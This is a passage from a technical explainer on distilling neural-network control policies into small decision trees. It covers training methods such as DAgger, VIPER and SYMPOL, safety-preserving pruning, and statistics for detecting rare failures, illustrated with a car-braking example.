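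The method also creates many candidates. In the researchers' version of the game Seaquest, 172 features give 14,706 pairwise differences, and the program ran out of memory. Removing features that never change left 54 features and 1,431 differences. Even with differences, no tree of up to 64 nodes matched the teacher on a simulated two-legged walker.

For the car, the designer can do better by adding the time to collision, d/v, to the state as a feature. "Time to collision at most 3 s" tests one feature, needs only two leaves and makes sense to any driver. A ratio can also express rules that a weighted sum can't. If the limit is three seconds on wet roads and two on dry roads, the tree can test the surface first and then the time to collision, which takes four leaves and is correct at every speed.

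Such a feature needs a definition for every state, including those where the closing speed is zero or the gap is growing. It can also magnify measurement errors. At a gap of 6 m and a closing speed of 1 m/s, overestimating the speed by 1 m/s halves the time to collision from six seconds to three and makes the car brake, while at 60 m and 20 m/s the same error changes it by less than 5%. A verifier that works with gaps and speeds still has to handle the same slanted boundary. The designer also has to know about a hazard before defining a feature for it. The time to collision with the vehicle ahead doesn't help when a pedestrian steps out from the side.

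## Training the small tree from a neural network

After the designer chooses a size limit and a type of split, a training method picks one tree from the many that meet those constraints. The method determines which states count most when leaves are scarce. Most methods fit the tree to a log of states and teacher actions, but they differ in where they get the states and how heavily they weight each one.

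### Copying the log

The simplest method, behavior cloning, trains the tree to copy the actions in the teacher's log, usually with a standard program called CART. CART finds the split that best separates the actions, places it at the top of the tree, then repeats the search on each side. It never revises an earlier split, which, as Marton notes, often leads to worse trees than choosing all the splits together.

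This step-by-step search can overlook a rare hazard even when the tree has room for another leaf. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 states at a node call for braking, and a candidate split puts those 10 on one side along with 30 harmless ones. "Cruise" is still the majority on both sides, so the split removes no errors. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem and explains that entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is, avoids it. The split lowers entropy because it raises the share of braking states on one side from 1% to 25%, and a later split can then isolate them.

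Copying has a deeper weakness, which is that the log contains only the states that the teacher gets into. If the tree brakes slightly late, the car ends up closer to the vehicle ahead than the teacher ever came, and the tree has learned nothing about what to do there. Li and colleagues cite a bound by Ross and Bagnell (2010) on how much damage this can do. If a copy disagrees with the teacher in a share ε of the teacher's states, and each step can cost at most one point, then

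cost of the tree ≤ cost of the teacher + T² · ε,

where T is the number of steps. Each of the T steps has a chance ε of a mistake, and one mistake can spoil up to T steps. On the car's 500-step trip, a tree that disagrees in only 0.1% of states could therefore lose 250 points, half of the maximum return.

### Labeling the states that the tree visits

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", fills the gaps in the log. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published it in 2011, and it works in four steps:

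1. Run the teacher, log its states and actions, and fit a first tree.
2. Run the tree, and record what the teacher would have done in each state that the tree reaches.
3. Add these states to the log and fit a new tree to everything collected so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the best of the trees.

The teacher must be able to provide actions for states that its own policy did not lead to. A neural network can do this with very little computation, although its actions may be poor in states that did not appear during its training.

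Training a tree on the states it reaches itself can make a large difference. Li and colleagues used VIPER, which builds on DAgger, to train Pong trees limited to a size of 80. The trees earned a perfect return of 21.0 when trained on states from their own games, but −7.6 when trained only on states from the teacher's games. Using logs of 50,000 and 100,000 samples, Kohler and colleagues found that DAgger did better than copying on both classic control tasks and simulated robots.

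DAgger also has a better guarantee. If u is the most that a single wrong action can cost when the teacher takes over right afterwards, then

cost of the tree ≤ cost of the teacher + u · T · ε + a small remainder,

where ε is now the lowest share of disagreements that any allowed tree could achieve on the collected states. When the teacher can recover from every mistake at a cost of two points, a disagreement rate of 0.1% costs at most about one point per trip. If one mistake can forfeit 250 points, the limit is 125. More data can't push ε to zero if the size limit is too tight, because even the best small tree will then disagree with the teacher somewhere.

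DAgger helps more with emergencies that the tree itself causes. If the tree tends to follow too closely, its own runs will contain many of the resulting emergencies, and the teacher will label them. But an emergency such as the vehicle ahead stopping suddenly, if it happens on one trip in 2,000, will appear no more often in the tree's runs than it did in the teacher's.

### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

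DAgger counts every disagreement equally. VIPER, the algorithm by Bastani and colleagues, changes one step of DAgger. Before fitting each tree, it draws a new training set from the log, picking each state with a probability proportional to its value gap. CART then fits the tree to this set as usual. A state with a gap of 250 appears about 2,500 times as often as one with a gap of 0.1.

The reasoning starts from an exact measure of loss. In a state s, a tree that takes action π(s) loses

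loss(s) = V(s) − Q(s, π(s)),

the teacher's expected future reward minus the reward to expect if the tree acts once and the teacher then takes over. Bastani and colleagues prove that the expected sum of these losses along the tree's own run equals the whole difference in return between teacher and tree. The one-leaf car tree confirms this. It loses 250 points at the first emergency state on one trip in 2,000, or 0.125 per trip on average, which is exactly the difference between 500 and 499.875.

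VIPER replaces this loss with a simpler upper limit, the value gap wherever tree and teacher disagree and zero elsewhere. The bound becomes

cost of the tree ≤ cost of the teacher + T · ε′ + a small remainder,

where ε′ is the average of this weighted disagreement. The factor u has disappeared, but the costs are now inside ε′. Suppose the costliest mistake in a task loses 250 points and the tree disagrees in 0.1% of states. DAgger's bound is 125 points wherever the disagreements are. VIPER's bound is 125 if they all occur in the costliest states, and one point if they occur where a mistake costs two. The bound is better only for a tree that is accurate in critical states.

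Neither guarantee covers decision trees, because both require a convex loss function (bowl-shaped, with no false low points) and a decision tree's loss is not convex. VIPER's guarantee also requires a number of rounds that grows with the square of the largest gap times T. Ignoring constants, this would be about 16 billion rounds for the car, whereas Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds for Pong.

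The exact loss correctly ranks the policies in their artificial left-or-right task, where the policy that agrees more with the teacher earns less reward. Suppose a run lasts 300 steps along a line of states. A policy that always goes left misses only the teacher's turn toward a reward of 300, so it agrees with the teacher in 99.7% of steps but earns nothing. A policy that always goes right agrees in only one step but earns almost 300. The exact loss averages 1 per step for the always-left policy and less than 1/300 for the always-right policy.

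With the weights that VIPER uses in practice, always-left still looks better. In nearly every state on the line, one of the three actions is unavailable, and trying it ends the run with no reward. The gap between the best and worst actions is therefore 300 almost everywhere, so every disagreement counts about the same. Li and colleagues criticize VIPER more generally for separating only right actions from wrong ones. If gentle braking would also prevent the crash, VIPER penalizes a tree that brakes gently as much as one that cruises.

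### The weights in the car example

Suppose that in the log of 2,000 trips each of the ten emergency states has a gap of 250, and that braking needlessly costs 0.1 points, so that each of the 999,990 ordinary states has a gap of 0.1. The total weights are

10 × 250 = 2,500 for the emergency and 999,990 × 0.1 = 99,999 for the rest.

The emergency's share of the training weight rises from 0.001% to 2.4% (2,500 / 102,499). A tree with a single leaf would still output "cruise". In a larger tree, any other distinction in the log that accounts for more than 2.4% of the weight gets a leaf before the emergency does. With the 1,000-point crash penalty, the emergency's share would be 11%.

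Resampling also can't add variety. If the program draws 100,000 states, about 2,440 will be copies of the same ten, all from one emergency at one range of speeds. The tree may learn thresholds that fit only this emergency.

If the log contains no emergency, the weight is zero however large the gap is. When emergencies happen on one trip in 2,000, a log of 2,000 trips has a 37% chance of containing none. Bastani and colleagues collected 800 games for Pong, and a log of 800 car trips would have a 67% chance of containing no emergency.

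The weighting also depends on the type of teacher. Some networks estimate Q, while others, trained with policy-gradient methods, only give a probability for each action. Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of that probability in place of Q for these networks. The gap then measures the teacher's confidence, which can be very different from how bad a mistake would be. If the teacher gives the wrong action a probability of 0.1% in the emergency and 1% on the open road, the gaps are about 6.9 and 4.6. The ten emergency states would then have 0.0015% of the weight, hardly more than without weighting.

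### What value weighting achieved

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with DAgger on Pong by finding the smallest tree that reached a given return:

| Return (maximum 21) | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

These counts include the leaves, so the tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves. Gaining the last point of return took another 642 nodes, about five times as many as the tree already had. On cart-pole, three nodes (one test and two leaves) were enough for a perfect return. On the half-cheetah robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and earned a return of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the teacher.

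Later comparisons found a smaller benefit. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) notes that the 2018 cart-pole runs lasted only 200 steps and had less randomness than the current version. On the 500-step version, VIPER's trees earned 457 at depth 5 and 480 at depth 8, while a simple form of DAgger earned 446 and 476. On a moon-landing task, VIPER earned −200 and −169 at those depths, while DAgger earned −197 and −150. One possible reason is that the teachers were trained with a policy-gradient method, for which VIPER's weights are a poor measure of how much reward a wrong action loses.

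Kohler and colleagues found that value weighting gave the best results on Atari games whose states list the positions of objects. They compared only weighted and unweighted DAgger on these games, running each five times. They couldn't test value weighting on the robots because it doesn't work with continuous actions. For classic control, they continued with the unweighted DAgger policies.

In very small trees, emphasizing value can even hurt. Li and colleagues built trees that minimize the exact loss on the teacher's log and compared them with plain copies on cart-pole, where the maximum was 200:

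| Maximum nodes | Plain copying | VIPER on the teacher's log | Exact loss only | Exact loss plus a penalty for disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 29 | 15 | 57 |
| 3 | 176 | 172 | 18 | 176 |
| 7 | 168 | 181 | 113 | 194 |
| 31 | 190 | 169 | 199 | 195 |

The paper explains that fitting the same data takes a larger tree when the program minimizes the exact loss. A tree that is too small to fit the data drifts into states that the log doesn't cover. Penalizing disagreement with the teacher brings the tree back to covered states, but the researchers chose the size of the penalty based on the returns, which makes the results in the last column look better than they should.

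In their driving simulator, which is closer to the car example, the car had to reach a destination without hitting pedestrians, who walked at random. Plain copying scored 15.4, VIPER on the teacher's log 15.6, the exact loss with the penalty 16.0, and the teacher 16.6. The spread within each method was about 7, so these differences are weak evidence. None of the comparisons of VIPER, DAgger and copying measured emergencies separately.

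### Training the tree without a teacher

Copying a neural network is an indirect way to get a tree that earns a high return. Neural networks learn through gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would affect the reward. A decision tree has no useful gradients, because a slight change in a threshold usually leaves every action the same and occasionally switches one abruptly to another.

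One way around this is to train a soft tree, in which each node sends a state left or right with some probability, and convert it to an ordinary "hard" tree at the end. The conversion can ruin the policy. In experiments by Marton and colleagues, soft trees scored the maximum of 500 on cart-pole but only 128 after conversion.

SYMPOL keeps the tree hard throughout training. At every node, the program computes a smooth value between 0 and 1 and rounds it, so each state takes exactly one path. It ignores the rounding when it calculates gradients, which makes them only approximate, but training directly improves the tree that later controls the system. A neural network still estimates future rewards during training, and the designer discards it afterwards.

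This kind of training is unstable because a change near the root sends many states down different paths. SYMPOL therefore collects more and more experience before each update, up to 128 times the initial amount. Without this increase, the average return on a continuous version of the mountain-car task fell from 94 to −144.

The table gives each policy's average return over 25 test runs, then its number of nodes after redundant branches were removed. Less negative returns are better.

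| Task | Network | SYMPOL | Distilled, depth 5 | Distilled, depth 8 | Soft tree after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500; 39 | 446; 62 | 476; 315 | 128; 14 |
| Acrobot (two-link pendulum) | −72 | −80; 79 | −97; 57 | −75; 173 | −205; 17 |
| Lunar lander | 241 | −57; 55 | −197; 60 | −150; 270 | −221; 20 |
| Mountain car | 95 | 94; 23 | 97; 61 | 96; 312 | −10; 3 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323; 56 | −1,251; 62 | −854; 388 | −1,343; 29 |

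On the pendulum, the directly trained tree did far better than a distilled tree with seven times as many nodes, so most of the distilled tree's shortfall came from the training method. On the lunar lander, SYMPOL did best among the trees but scored 298 points below the network. The soft tree earned only −124 even before conversion. A better tree of this size may exist, because training with gradients can't rule one out.

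### Searching for the best tree of a given size

An exhaustive search can rule it out if the designer has a model of the system and the search finishes. Andriushchenko and colleagues avoid checking every tree by dealing with whole families at once:

1. Start with the family of all trees up to the allowed depth.
2. For each state, list every action that at least one tree in the family would take, and compute the best policy that uses only listed actions. This policy may combine decisions that no single tree can make, so its value is an upper limit for the family.
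3. If the upper limit is no better than the best tree found so far, discard the family.
4. Otherwise, check whether some tree in the family produces exactly this policy. If one does, record it as the new best. If not, split the family in two and repeat from step 2 with each half.

With 20 minutes per run, the search rarely covered all the families, but the trees it found were often good. For one communication protocol, a tree with ten tests achieved 93% of the possible improvement over random behavior. The tree that dtControl built to copy an optimal policy exactly was about 38 times as large. In a maze, a tree 1/25 the size of dtControl's achieved only 76% of the possible improvement.

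For larger systems, the researchers started from dtControl's tree and searched for smaller replacements for parts of it, allowing a total loss of 1%. One tree, for a model with 1.5 million states, shrank from 236 tests to 22, while another shrank only from 841 to 452.

Some of these savings depend on a fallback in which the controller picks at random among the available actions when a leaf gives an unavailable one. In two large models, a single leaf with this fallback was optimal. A safety engineer should check this fallback, because a fixed safe response would be better than a random action in a hazardous state.

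SPOT, the method by Xiong and colleagues, alternates between two steps. It computes the expected future reward under the current tree, then searches for the tree whose actions look best given those rewards. Once the rewards are fixed, the program can evaluate each state separately and in parallel. For one protocol, this reduced the time for a single search to 16 seconds, from more than three hours with a commercial solver.

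The next table compares SPOT with Vos and Verwer's optimizer after each ran for an hour. Returns are normalized so that the best policy of any size scores 1.

| Task | Vos and Verwer, depth 3 | SPOT, depth 3 | Vos and Verwer, depth 4 | SPOT, depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger and antelope | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| System administration | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Wireless network | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
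| FireWire protocol | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.64 |

Every tree of depth 3 is also allowed at depth 4, so the best possible return can't fall when the limit rises. The drop from 0.99 to 0.38 on the wireless network shows only that the search ran out of time. SPOT's failure on FireWire at depth 3 also came from the search, because SPOT reached 0.64 at that depth when it started from a tree the other optimizer had found in five minutes. A designer who sees a poor result at a small size should therefore try other starting points before raising the limit. Xiong and colleagues prove that SPOT converges to an optimal policy only if some tree within the limit can represent one, and a tight limit may rule out every such tree.

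### Why the best tree may still crash

Even a perfect search can return a tree that crashes the car in every emergency. For example, suppose the designer allows two leaves with axis-aligned splits and compares a tree that always cruises with one that brakes whenever the gap is at most 60 m. In normal traffic, the gap is below 60 m during 100 steps of each trip, and each needless braking lowers the score by 0.1 points.

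| | Always cruise | Brake within 60 m |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 499.875 | about 490 |
| Crashes per trip | 0.05% | 0% |
| Crashes per emergency | 100% | 0% |

Maximizing average return selects the tree that never brakes. Braking for the emergency adds only 250 / 2,000 = 0.125 points per trip, so a tree that brakes scores lower once it causes more than 1.25 needless brakings per trip. More computing time won't help, because the search already finds the best tree for this objective, and the objective is wrong.

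The methods by Andriushchenko and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues both maximize a single number, such as the expected reward. SPOT's derivation weights each state in proportion to how often the current tree is expected to visit it, so a rare hazard has almost no influence. In their experiments, Xiong and colleagues set all these weights to 1, which gives rare states as much influence as common ones during the search. But the program then returns whichever of its trees has the highest expected return, which again depends on how often each state is visited.

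A large enough crash penalty can reverse the result. To make up for the 10 points that needless braking loses, a crash would have to lose more than 20,000 points. A crash already loses 250 points of reward, so the penalty would have to be more than 19,750, far above the 1,000-point penalty. The penalty needed depends on traffic and on which trees are available, so the designer can't know it in advance.

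A violation constraint avoids this guesswork. The program looks for the tree with the highest return among those whose probability of a violation is at most δ. The designer has to choose carefully what that probability refers to. Even with a limit of 0.1% per trip, the tree that never brakes is allowed, because emergencies occur on only 0.05% of trips. If the limit applies to runs that start in hazardous states, that tree has a violation rate of 100%, so the program rejects it and selects the braking tree, whose return is about 2% lower.

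If no tree within the size limit satisfies the constraint, a search that finishes can prove it, and the designer then knows that the policy needs a larger tree or different splits. The constraint may also slow the search. SPOT is fast because it can evaluate each state separately, but a limit on total violations depends on all the states at once.

### Adding hazards to the training runs

Designers who train with DAgger, VIPER or SYMPOL can get a similar effect by making emergencies more common in the simulator. If a share h of training trips contain an emergency, always cruising loses 250h points per trip, while braking within 60 m still loses about 10. Braking scores better once h exceeds 4%, which is 80 times the natural rate.

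Unlike resampling, this method produces new emergencies. If 10% of 2,000 trips contain one, the log has 200 emergencies at different gaps and speeds, with ten states each, instead of ten states from a single emergency. These 2,000 states are still only 0.2% of the log, but VIPER's weighting gives them 83% of the total training weight.

Marton and colleagues describe a case in which varied training runs corrected a tree. An agent had to cross a small grid to reach a goal without stepping into lava, and the goal and lava were always in the same places. SYMPOL solved the task, but the tree showed that the agent had learned only to follow a wall and avoid stepping directly into lava. When the researchers moved the goal and lava, the agent got stuck. After they retrained it with random positions, the new tree went around the lava and headed for the goal wherever it was.

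Training runs should start early enough that braking can still prevent a crash, and they should cover the whole range of speeds. A car moving at 20 m/s that starts 10 m behind a stopped vehicle would reach it in half a second. If no action can prevent the crash, the tree learns nothing useful from the teacher's choice. The designer also has to check that the teacher handles the starting states well, because the tree will copy the teacher's mistakes.

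Too many emergencies in training make a tree overcautious. A tree trained on 10% emergencies may brake at gaps where real traffic rarely requires it. Average returns from such training runs are also misleading unless the designer corrects for the extra emergencies, here by counting each emergency trip 0.005 times and each ordinary trip 1.11 times.

Choosing the final tree can still undo this work. DAgger and VIPER produce a new tree in every round and keep the one that scores best in validation. If emergencies occur at their natural rate in the validation runs, a tree that never brakes can score highest by a fraction of a point. The designer can prevent this by first discarding every tree that exceeds the allowed violation rate in runs that start from hazardous states, and then choosing the one with the highest return from the rest.

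## Pruning without removing emergency branches

If a trained tree is over the size limit, the designer can shrink it by pruning, which means removing branches. Some cuts don't change any of the tree's actions. Others replace a branch with a single leaf and change what the tree does in some states. The standard ways of choosing these cuts tend to remove emergency branches first.

### Cuts that change no action

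If both leaves below a test have the action "cruise", the test makes no difference, and one "cruise" leaf can replace all three nodes. Ringer and Tokic do this after every other cut. Such pairs appear because the distillation method doesn't penalize unnecessary splits, and because earlier cuts remove the alternative action.

The designer can also drop a branch that no state can reach. Sometimes logic alone shows that a branch is unreachable, as when the test "gap above 20 m" sits below "gap at most 15 m". Other cases require a model of the system. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot on a hillside that has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and that slides south in 10% of its moves. A tree that copies the best policy exactly has 33 nodes. The model shows, for example, that the robot never enters one column of the map under this policy.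 Leaving out such irrelevant states shrinks the tree to 21 nodes with the same chance of success.

Pruning branches that look unreachable in a model is only as safe as the model is complete, because such a branch may be the tree's only response to something the model omits, such as a sensor fault. A branch may also have no visits in a log because the emergency it handles has not happened yet.

Kinská and colleagues also drop states in which no choice can affect the objective. If the objective is only to avoid a collision, that includes every state where a collision is already certain. A controller using the smaller tree might then hit the obstacle at full speed, although braking would have softened the impact.

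### How standard methods choose what to cut

Cost-complexity pruning gives every tree T a score,

R_α(T) = R(T) + α · (number of leaves in T),

where R(T) is the share of logged states in which the tree disagrees with the teacher, and α is the price of a leaf. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, a manual page for a widely used software library, explains how a program finds the pruned tree with the lowest score. For each inner node t, the program computes the price at which keeping the branch T_t and replacing it with one leaf would score the same:

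α_eff(t) = (R(t) − R(T_t)) / (number of leaves in T_t − 1).

R(t) is the error if node t becomes a leaf. The program prunes the branch below the node with the lowest α_eff, called the "weakest link". It then recalculates α_eff for the remaining nodes and repeats until the lowest value exceeds α.

Suppose the car's teacher also eases off the accelerator in 3,000 of the million logged states, and a branch with four leaves determines when. Removing that branch adds 3,000 errors and reduces the leaf count by three, so its α_eff is 0.003 / 3 = 0.001. Removing the two-leaf emergency branch adds ten errors and reduces the leaf count by one, so its α_eff is 0.00001. This is 100 times smaller, so the emergency branch is pruned before the other one.

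The other common methods have the same tendency:

- Pruning by depth replaces everything below a certain level with leaves that output the most common action. Training usually puts the splits that correct the most errors near the root, so a rule for ten states tends to end up deep in the tree.
- Pruning by impurity turns a node into a leaf when one action dominates there. Ringer and Tokic measure impurity as 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of states with action k. If 10 of 1,000 states call for braking, the impurity is 1 − (0.01² + 0.99²) = 0.0198, compared with 0.5 for an even mix, so the node looks almost pure.
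- Pruning by visit count removes the nodes that the tree uses least. The emergency branch gets ten visits in a million steps.

Chawla (2003), in *C4.5 and Imbalanced Data sets*, observed this loss in ordinary classification. Across five datasets in which the rarer class made up 1% to 35% of cases, pruned trees usually ranked cases less accurately than unpruned ones, because pruning removed small leaves that belonged to the rare class. Pruning could help when Chawla balanced the classes before training.

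Another remedy is to weight errors by how serious they are. In the car example, the ratio of the value gaps is 2,500. If a missed braking counts 2,500 times as much as a needless one, the emergency branch's α_eff rises to 0.025 and the other branch is pruned first. At a weight of 100, the two would tie. In *Pruning Decision Trees with Misclassification Costs*, Bradford, Kunz and colleagues (1998) tried weights of 10 and 100 for the rarer class on ten datasets. Cost-complexity pruning reduced the average tree size from 670 to 47 and 27, but the unpruned trees had misclassification costs about as low. So when some mistakes are much worse than others, pruning may make a tree easier to read without making it better at avoiding the serious ones.

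### Checking the return after each cut

Ringer and Tokic compared pruning by depth, impurity and visit count on trees with up to 1,024 leaves. Their visit-count method did best in most tasks. It also checks the return as it goes, because, as they remark, some rarely visited nodes are crucial to keeping the return high. It works in four steps:

1. Run the tree and count the visits to each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes, 32 at a time for a tree with 1,024 leaves.
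3. Run the smaller tree and keep it if its return is high enough. Otherwise, halve the batch and try each half, so that only the nodes responsible for the loss stay.
4. Merge sibling leaves with the same action and start again. When nothing more can go, retry the nodes that failed earlier, and stop if they fail again.

A pruned tree has to earn at least

R_min = min(max(R_previous − Δ, Φ), Γ),

where Δ is the loss allowed per round, Φ is a fixed floor, and Γ is the original return minus Δ. Γ stops the requirement from rising when a pruned tree happens to score better than the original. For the car, a 5% tolerance and a floor of 90% give Δ = 25, Φ = 450 and Γ = 475. The first pruned tree has to earn 475. If it earns 480, the next one has to earn only 455, and no tree may earn less than 450. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix takes the lower of the two limits instead of the higher, which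 would let small losses add up past the floor, so anyone reusing the method should follow the formula.

On a moon-landing task with continuous controls, the method produced these trees, among others:

| Leaves | Return | Share of teacher's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 | 83.2% |
| 117 | 149.0 ± 162.1 | 56.6% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 | 63.9% |

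The return falls, recovers, and falls again when one more leaf is removed. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning can improve a tree by removing branches that overfit the training data. The difference between 32 and 31 leaves could also easily be luck if each tree was tested on 20 landings, but luck would be a less likely explanation with 100. Either way, a designer can't assume that a tree sized between two tested trees will perform somewhere between them.

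Scores varied widely between landings with the same tree, but the spread doesn't show how many landings ended in a crash. If the figure after "±" is a standard deviation, the 117-leaf result would fit a tree that scores 240 on 76% of landings and crashes with a score of −139 on the rest. It would fit equally well if the tree never crashed but scored 311 on half its landings and −13 on the other half, perhaps because the lander hovered until time ran out. The 32-leaf tree's scores vary less than the 1,024-leaf tree's, but the smaller tree could still have lost the response to a rare fault that no test landing included.

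### Why a return check lets the braking branch go

Cutting the car's braking branch lowers the average return by 0.125 points, well within the 25-point loss the rule allows. The rule would reject a cut that causes 250-point crashes only if they happened on more than 10% of trips, which is 200 times the rate of emergencies.

The tolerance would have to be below 0.025% to reject this cut, and hardly anything could then be pruned. Suppose another branch prevents two needless brakings per trip, which cost 0.1 points each. Removing that branch loses 0.2 points, which is more return than removing the braking branch loses, so a tolerance strict enough to protect the braking branch would protect this one too.

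Exact calculation doesn't protect emergency branches either if the program still averages over ordinary trips. For small trees, Kinská and colleagues try every cut that would turn a test with two leaves into one leaf. A model checker, which computes probabilities exactly from a model, evaluates each resulting tree. The tool then makes the cut that lowers the objective least, as long as the total loss stays within a tolerance ε. If the car's objective is its return, this procedure removes the braking branch before the one that prevents needless braking. Even if the objective is the probability of a trip without a crash, a tolerance of 0.001 allows the tool to remove the braking branch.

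With that tolerance, the hillside robot's tree shrinks from 21 nodes to five. The robot now climbs to the top edge, moves right and comes down, with a small extra risk of sliding into an obstacle on the way up. In another example, two stations share a data line and must deliver their messages quickly. Raising ε from 0.000001 to 0.01 shrinks the tree from five nodes to three and removes the branch that handles collisions between messages. Collisions only waste time, so removing it is reasonable, but the same procedure would remove a branch that prevents a rare injury. At ε = 0.01, 18 of the 38 benchmarks needed only a single leaf.

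Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use a model checker to directly measure safety before and after pruning. They prune connections in neural networks rather than branches of trees. Disconnecting one input from a collision-avoidance network lowered its probability of avoiding a collision from 0.68 to 0.25. Disconnecting one input from a taxi controller left its probability of completing two jobs at 1. This check can expose a cut that matters on many runs, but a cut that matters on one run in 2,000 would change the measured probability by only about 0.0005, unless the runs start in the emergency.

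### Rules that protect emergency branches

Before pruning, the designer can run every state on the hazard list through the tree and mark the branches those states reach. The simplest rule is to forbid any cut that changes an action on a marked branch. This may leave little to prune, because a tree can have many leaves for hazardous states even when one action would be acceptable in all of them.

*SOS* (Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues, 2019) uses a more flexible rule. Each leaf lists the actions that are safe in all of its states, and two sibling leaves may merge only if their lists overlap. If one leaf allows only slowing down and the other allows slowing down or holding speed, the merged leaf allows only slowing down. Ashok and colleagues reject the usual majority vote because it could choose an action that is safe in most of a leaf's states but unsafe in the others.

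This rule reduces performance. Ashok and colleagues applied it to a cruise-control policy that has to keep a safe distance but otherwise follow the car in front as closely as possible. They pruned the set of safe actions, then searched for the best policy using the remaining actions. Two rounds of pruning kept the policy safe and reduced the final tree from 2,713 nodes to 1,267, but increased the total following distance by 61%. With an additional limit on splitting small groups of states, the tree had 1,131 nodes and the policy was still safe, but the distance was more than five times the original.

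The car's three-question tree has the same trade-off. Its last question brakes if the gap is at most 60 m and cruises otherwise. Replacing that question with "cruise" makes the tree miss 56% of the region where it should brake. Replacing it with "brake" leaves no misses, but needless braking rises from 27% to 70% of the harmless region. Even if every action is safe, the system may not achieve its goal. *dtControl 2.0* (2021) warns that narrowing a policy to fewer safe actions can break a guarantee of reaching a target, as when a car that is always allowed to brake does nothing else and never arrives.

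The designer should also test every cut on runs that start in hazardous states, and compare the violation rate with that of the original tree. Comparing it only with the previous tree would let 20 cuts that each add half a percentage point raise the rate by ten points. In the car example, the two kinds of test give different answers:

| Cut | Loss of average return | Crashes in emergency runs | 5% return rule | Hazard test |
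|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge two "cruise" leaves | 0 | 0% | accept | accept |
| Allow two more needless brakings per trip | 0.2 | 0% | accept | accept |
| Remove the braking branch | 0.125 | 100% | accept | reject |

Each type of emergency needs its own violation rate. If icy roads make up 1% of the hazardous runs, removing the only branch for ice raises the overall rate by at most one percentage point. Ordinary runs matter too, because a cut can make emergencies more common even if it leaves every emergency branch in place. For example, removing the branch that eases off the accelerator might bring the car too close to other vehicles more often. The designer can detect this by counting how often the car enters a hazardous state before and after the cut.

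The marks and tests cover only the hazards on the list, so an unmarked branch may still protect against one that nobody thought of. It therefore helps to keep a record of cuts. Ringer and Tokic log every accepted edit with its effect on the return. A safety record should also include the test removed from the tree, the old and new actions, the hazardous states affected, and the violation rates before and after. If a new type of emergency is discovered later, an engineer can check whether the original tree had a branch for it and restore that branch.

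Sometimes the protected branches alone exceed the size limit. The designer then has to raise the limit or find better tests. For the cruise-control policy, Ashok and colleagues built a tree with 25 nodes by testing features from the physics of driving, such as the time until the car in front would reach its minimum speed if it kept slowing down. This reduced the tree's size far more than any of their pruning did.

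## Testing for failures that are rare

Once the tree is within the size limit, the designer can run it in a simulator and count the failures. If failures are rare, most tests of ordinary length contain none, so a clean result may mean only that the test was too short.

### How many runs it takes

If a tree fails in a share p of episodes, then n independent episodes contain no failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This is close to e^(−pn), which drops to 5% when pn is about 3. It therefore takes about 3/p episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The car tree that never brakes crashes on one trip in 2,000:

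| Test trips | Chance of seeing no crash |
|---|---|
| 100 | 95% |
| 2,000 | 37% |
| 6,000 | 5% |

By the same calculation, p is at most about 3/n at 95% confidence after n episodes without a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder for surgeons, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. After 100 trips without a crash, the car's crash rate could still be 3%, which is 60 times the rate of the tree that never brakes.

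*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) shows how unreliable a short test can be. Its robot skills had to succeed in at least 95 of 100 episodes with no safety aborts. A skill that aborts in 1% of episodes would still meet the no-abort rule 37% of the time. Of two attempts at a skill for placing a phone on a stand, one passed with no aborts and the other failed with one, which is almost no evidence that the first was safer. The researchers then ran four borderline skills on 300 new layouts. All four succeeded in 96% to 97% of episodes, but their abort rates varied from almost zero to somewhere between 3% and 4%.

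Testing several trees makes a lucky pass more likely. If a designer trains five trees that each fail in 1% of episodes, there is a 90% chance that at least one gets through 100 episodes without a failure. The chosen tree therefore needs another test on new episodes.

Measuring a failure rate takes far more runs than seeing one failure. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies a four-legged robot that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. On average, it takes about 2,800 runs to see one failure and about 280,000 to see 100, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%.

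Testing parts of the system separately doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the car has a tree and a separate emergency brake, and each passes 3,000 tests without a failure. Each then fails at most once in 1,000 uses. Multiplying these limits to get one in a million assumes that the two fail independently, but fog might blind both. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a limit by Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) that doesn't need this assumption. Here it is 3 / (3,000 + 3,000), or one in 2,000, the same as for 6,000 clean tests of the complete car.

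### Cart-pole trees with 2 to 128 leaves

König and colleagues could not prove six cart-pole trees safe for 200 steps, and they could prove one of those safe for only 27. All six had averaged at least 490 of 500 points over 30 episodes. VIPER produced three of the trees, with depths of 3, 9 and 10, and SYMPOL produced the other three, each with a depth of 7.

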